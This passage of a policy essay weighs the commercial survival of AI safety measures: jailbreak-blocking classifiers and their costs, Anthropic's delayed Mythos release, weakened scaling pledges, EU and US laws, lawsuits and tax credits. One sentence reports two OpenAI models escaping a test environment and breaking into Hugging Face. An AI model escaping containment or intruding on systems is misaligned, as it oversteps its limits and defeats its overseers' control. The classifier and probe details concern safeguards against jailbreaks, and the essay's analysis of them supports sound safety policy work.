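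In automated tests with new jailbreaks, Claude refused 14% of the attempts without the filters and more than 95% with them. The filters also added 23.7% to the computing power needed to run the model and made Claude refuse another 0.38% of ordinary requests, or about one in 260. Sharma and colleagues considered these increases small enough for real use. A year later, many of the same researchers conceded in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) that the increases had made the system less practical to deploy.

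Cunningham and colleagues made the filters cheaper and harder to beat in three steps:

1. They had a single classifier read the request and the answer together. Testers then found serious weaknesses less than half as often, but the system cost 50% more.
2. They put a smaller classifier in front, which passed only about 10% of conversations on to the larger one. Together with newer models and faster software, this made the system 5.4 times cheaper.
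3. They replaced the smaller classifier with a probe, which costs almost nothing to run. It passed on about 5.5% of conversations.

The final system needs only 3.5% as much extra computing power as the older design, which added 23.7%. That makes its overhead about 0.8%, close to the figure of roughly 1% in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. Needless refusals fell by about a third in a like-for-like comparison, from the 0.073% of requests that Cunningham and colleagues measured for the older design to 0.05% for the new one. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, which uses a figure of 0.38% for the older design instead.

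Most customers gain nothing from a filter against weapons. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, according to Dario Amodei, biologists joke about how strict Anthropic's safeguards are and rivals sometimes use this to win customers. But the filters may pay for themselves by preventing a disaster that would ruin the company. Suppose a developer spends $1bn a year running its models, and helping with a biological attack would cost it $10bn in lawsuits and lost customers. The first filters would cost $237m a year, so to break even they would need to lower the yearly chance of such an attack by about 2.4 percentage points. The new ones would cost about $10m a year and need to lower it by only 0.1 points.

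The first version is therefore the better counterexample to the survival claim. Anthropic switched on this level of protection in May 2025, when no law required it, and has kept it for more than 18 months. The case is still not clear-cut, because some other companies adopted similar filters, which reduced Anthropic's disadvantage, and the filters became cheap before Anthropic had competed for long enough to show whether it would keep paying for the expensive ones.

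The fall in cost fits the weak version of the Porter hypothesis, in which a constraint leads firms to find cheaper ways to meet it. The constraint was Anthropic's own Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the safeguards that more dangerous models would need. Anthropic (2026) says the policy pushed it to develop the filters, but there is no similar company without such a policy to compare Anthropic with. Google DeepMind also built very cheap probes, for detecting cyberattacks, so developers may look for these savings whatever the source of the pressure.

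### The delayed release of Claude Mythos

Anthropic's Claude Mythos is very good at finding security flaws, which helps both people who repair software and people who attack it. Anthropic had models of this class in February 2026 but, according to Amodei, did not make them generally available until June, when stronger safeguards against cyberattacks were ready. In the meantime, Anthropic shared them with just a few partners that defend computer systems against attack.

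In a Bloomberg interview that June, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), Amodei said that withholding Mythos had hurt the company commercially. He added that Mythos had found 271 new vulnerabilities in the web browser Firefox and thousands more inside private companies. Constantin reports that in October he wrote that Anthropic had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

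Amodei gave no figure for the lost sales, though he did say that cutting off customers in China cost several hundred million dollars. In his October post, he was replying to criticism of Anthropic's conduct from Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, so Amodei had good reason to stress the company's sacrifices. Anthropic could also afford to wait. Its revenue more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026, and customers were already complaining about usage limits on its models. It might not have had the computing power to serve everyone who wanted Mythos.

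The US government may also have influenced the timing. *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) reported in late June that the government had released the model to some American companies, which suggests officials had some control over access by then.

The delay is good evidence that a leading developer will give up some money for safety. It is weaker evidence against the claim that safety techniques must be profitable to survive, because a company can bear a four-month loss more easily than one that continues for years. The protection was also temporary. By October, Anthropic said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting security flaws. Still, a few months' head start is valuable if defenders use it to repair those flaws.

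### How company commitments give way

A company can drop a safeguard that it keeps voluntarily. A clause OpenAI introduced in 2025 lets it adjust its safeguards in response to rivals without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than its rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause still drew criticism.

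The third condition is weaker than it sounds. Suppose a rival's unprotected model creates a 10% chance of a disaster, and loosening OpenAI's safeguards would raise this to 10.5%. OpenAI could reasonably call that a small increase, and a third developer could then say the same about going from 10.5% to 11%. Each might be right about its own contribution, but no developer would have a strong reason to restore its safeguards first.

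Anthropic's policy has changed more. The 2023 version said the company would not train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safety measures kept the risks acceptable. Many people understood this as a promise to pause if necessary, but Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that it was never unconditional. A footnote let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, and the second version extended this to any case where a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections.

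In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. Semafor reported that one executive had told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The current version of the policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), argues that if one developer paused while others went on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It concedes that this has not yet happened.

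Anthropic still promises filters at least as robust as the first Constitutional Classifiers, whatever its rivals do. But it now only recommends, for the industry as a whole, protecting models from theft by the most capable governments. Anthropic says it could introduce the existing safeguards at reasonable cost, while the strictest security standard it had considered is currently impossible and would probably need help from national security agencies. In terms of the survival condition, Anthropic kept the commitments that its spare profit (s) could cover and made the more expensive ones depend on others.

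Anthropic also made three promises that depend on its competitors. If it has a clear lead in highly capable AI, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its close competitors have strong safety measures, it will delay until it matches them. If one competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a serious effort to do so. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but it has made no firm promise for a close race against a careless rival, where competition does most to discourage safety.

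Williams and Freund disliked Anthropic's revision of its policy at first but came to see it more favourably. They doubted that Anthropic would have paused, and the old policy had given it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold. They also worry that other companies will use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. This is a real danger because 11 companies adopted similar frameworks after Anthropic published the first one.

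### What the AI laws require

A law can keep a technique in use if it requires the technique, or a result that developers can't achieve without it. None of the main AI laws names a particular technique.

The European Union's AI Act has the strongest requirements. Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most capable models must also run tests that include deliberate attacks, reduce any serious risks to society, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A voluntary code of practice describes one way to comply. A developer could use filters, refusal training or another method, as long as it can show that the risks are under control.

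These duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to the European market and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a developer with a turnover of €20bn, the largest possible fine is €600m. Even a 2% annual chance of paying it is an expected cost of €12m a year. That would be enough to keep the new filters in the earlier example, but far from enough to keep the first ones.

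The size of the fine matters less if nobody notices the violation. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the new powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Even so, the EU's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*), and by November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

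But the EU still learns much of what it knows from the companies themselves. In July OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had found out from a company blog post. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), published by the Chinese business news site Yicai, covers this and notes that the EU has postponed a separate set of rules, for AI in high-risk uses, to December 2027 and August 2028.

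California's SB 53 requires less. The largest developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it and report serious incidents to the state. The maximum penalty for a violation is $1m, so a 2% chance of paying it has an expected cost of only $20,000. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, is similar.

SB 53 makes it riskier for a developer to ignore its own framework, but it also gives the developer a reason to promise little in it. Anthropic has a separate compliance framework for its legal duties, so the law does not automatically enforce everything in its scaling policy.

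| Source of pressure | Main demand on developers | Technique, result or disclosure? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Test the most capable models, reduce serious risks, secure the models and report incidents | A loosely defined result, along with required procedures and disclosure |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a risk framework, follow it and report incidents | Mostly disclosure, plus whatever the developer has promised |
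| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California's | Mostly disclosure |
| Lawsuits | Pay for harm that a court blames on the developer | A result |

Supporters of the narrow version of the Porter hypothesis, which holds that flexible regulation encourages innovation, would welcome laws that don't require specific techniques, though the environmental evidence for that version is unsettled. A law requiring the first Constitutional Classifiers in 2025 might have discouraged Anthropic from replacing them with something cheaper and better.

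A flexible environmental rule limits something an inspector can measure, such as tons of sulphur dioxide, but no instrument measures how much a model raises the risk of a biological attack. Anthropic found that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that the risk was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial, which gave ambiguous results and took so long that more powerful models were available by the end. If the developer can't tell whether its model has crossed a threshold, a regulator will find it hard to prove that the safeguards are inadequate.

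### Lawsuits and insurance

Lawsuits make harm expensive for a company but leave it to decide how to prevent that harm. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself in 2024. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case go ahead. That November the company, which was also under pressure from politicians and regulators, stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots, and it lost some users as a result. In January 2026 it agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families.

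A developer that keeps a safeguard only for fear of lawsuits doesn't contradict the claim that techniques must be profitable to survive, because avoided damages count towards profit. Lawsuits can make safety profitable, but mostly where a victim can show who caused the harm. They do less to discourage the largest risks. A developer worth $50bn can't pay for a $500bn disaster, so at most a tenth of the damage affects its decisions.

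Voluntary safeguards may also become harder to drop as more developers adopt them. Arbel (2026) notes in *Catalytic Regulation* that common safety practices can help define "reasonable care", the standard courts use to decide whether somebody was negligent. Once most developers filter requests about biological weapons, a developer that removes its filter would find it harder to show in court that it took reasonable care.

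Insurers could charge developers a yearly premium to cover rare, distant losses, with a discount for those that keep their safeguards. But some insurers would rather avoid the risk, and since January 2026 American insurers have been able to add standard wording to business liability policies that excludes harm from generative AI. A business without cover has more reason to choose a reliable model, but the exclusion gives developers no reward for protecting outsiders.

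### Government purchasing

A government can also make safety profitable by buying only from developers that provide it. Arbel proposes a charter that would give companies with strong safety records priority for federal contracts, faster security clearances and access to government data for safety research. These benefits would raise the revenue from a safeguard (v) without a new penalty.

The same buying power can work against a safeguard. In early 2026 Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon over the company's refusal to let Claude be used for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. TBPN Digest's *Dario Amodei publicly apologizes for leaked internal memo* (2026) reports that President Trump called for removing Anthropic from federal contracts and that the Defense Secretary designated it a supply chain risk. The dispute was over usage limits rather than technical safeguards, but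 a company considering either would notice that a large customer had punished a developer for restricting the use of its model.

### Tax credits and the relabelling problem

Arbel uses the term "catalytic regulation" for rewards that encourage safety where mandates are not politically feasible. The main example is a tax credit for safety research. *Racing to Safety*, by Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, proposes combining this credit with incentives for customers and a way to take back tax benefits from unsafe developers. An earlier version of the plan, summarised in TaxProf Blog's *Eyal & Arbel*, also included escalating tax penalties.

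A research tax credit may do little to keep an existing technique in use. *AI Security Tax Incentive*, a proposal from the American policy group ARI, would offer a 25% credit to developers whose spending on safety and security research exceeds the previous year's. A developer that spends $100m one year and $120m the next would qualify, but if it then kept spending $120m a year, it would get nothing more. The credit rewards growth in research, which may lead to cheaper safeguards, but it doesn't cover the cost of running existing ones.

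Arbel's credit for customers would do more to cover the continuing cost of safety techniques. A business that bought AI from a certified provider might get back 10% of what it paid. The provider could then charge about 11% more than an uncertified rival at no extra cost to its customers. If computing power made up half its price, the original Constitutional Classifiers would have raised its costs by about 12% of the price, slightly more than the credit would cover. The new classifiers would raise them by about 0.5%. But the certificate would have to cover properties such as resistance to deception, which nobody can yet test reliably.

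A more basic objection is that companies could collect the money for work they would have done anyway. Ren and colleagues found that many supposed safety scores rise with general ability. ARI's list of eligible research is also very broad, including data privacy and better ways for people to work with AI, both of which customers already pay for.

Arbel replies that companies already have all the incentive they need to invest in capabilities, so it would be irrational to risk their reputations by diverting a modest safety subsidy to that work. This addresses the fear that subsidies would speed up AI, but not the worry about relabelling. A company could describe part of its ordinary product research as safety work and claim the credit without diverting anything.

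Arbel's best precedent, the tax credit the United States introduced in 1983 for research on drugs for rare diseases, avoids this problem because its results are easy to check. Regulators have since approved hundreds of these drugs. They can test whether a drug works for a particular disease, but a tax inspector has no similar test for whether an interpretability paper made anyone safer. The specialist audits that Arbel and Eyal-Cohen propose would help, but the auditors would have to judge what the company would have done without the credit.

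The history of seat belts suggests that rewards and rules work best when the rewards come first. Ford offered belts for $9 in 1956 and gained no advantage from them. Volvo made the three-point belt standard in 1959, let other companies use the design, and built a reputation for safety that helped it sell cars. Volvo showed that the belt was practical and that some buyers valued it. In 1968, American law began requiring seat belts in new passenger cars, including those whose makers and buyers had not chosen them.

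### Could developers move elsewhere?

Critics of national rules argue that developers or their customers will go to a country without such rules. Environmental economists have studied the same concern about factories. Dechezleprêtre and Sato's review found that strict environmental rules have some effect on trade and where firms build plants, but that it is small compared with other influences.

A developer can't escape a rule by moving its offices if the rule applies wherever the developer sells. The EU's AI Act covers foreign companies that offer their models in Europe, so a developer can avoid it only by giving up European customers. If Europe provided 20% of a developer's profit and complying everywhere cost 5% of that profit total, the developer would stay and comply. Arbel describes a similar case in which manufacturers in South Korea, Japan and China redesigned their household appliances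 to qualify for tax advantages that the United States offered for efficient products.

A safety rule in one market can also benefit people in others, depending on the technique developers use to comply. Training a separate model for each market is expensive, so a developer that changes its training to satisfy European regulators will probably sell the safer model everywhere. But a filter runs alongside the model, so the developer can switch it off for customers in other countries. EU rules could therefore make developers use filters in Europe while the same models answer dangerous requests elsewhere.

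That would matter little for a safeguard against bad advice, because it mostly protects customers in the country that made the rule. It matters far more for safeguards against weapons and cyberattacks, since the victims may live anywhere. Someone planning an attack could also download a model whose developer sells nothing in Europe.
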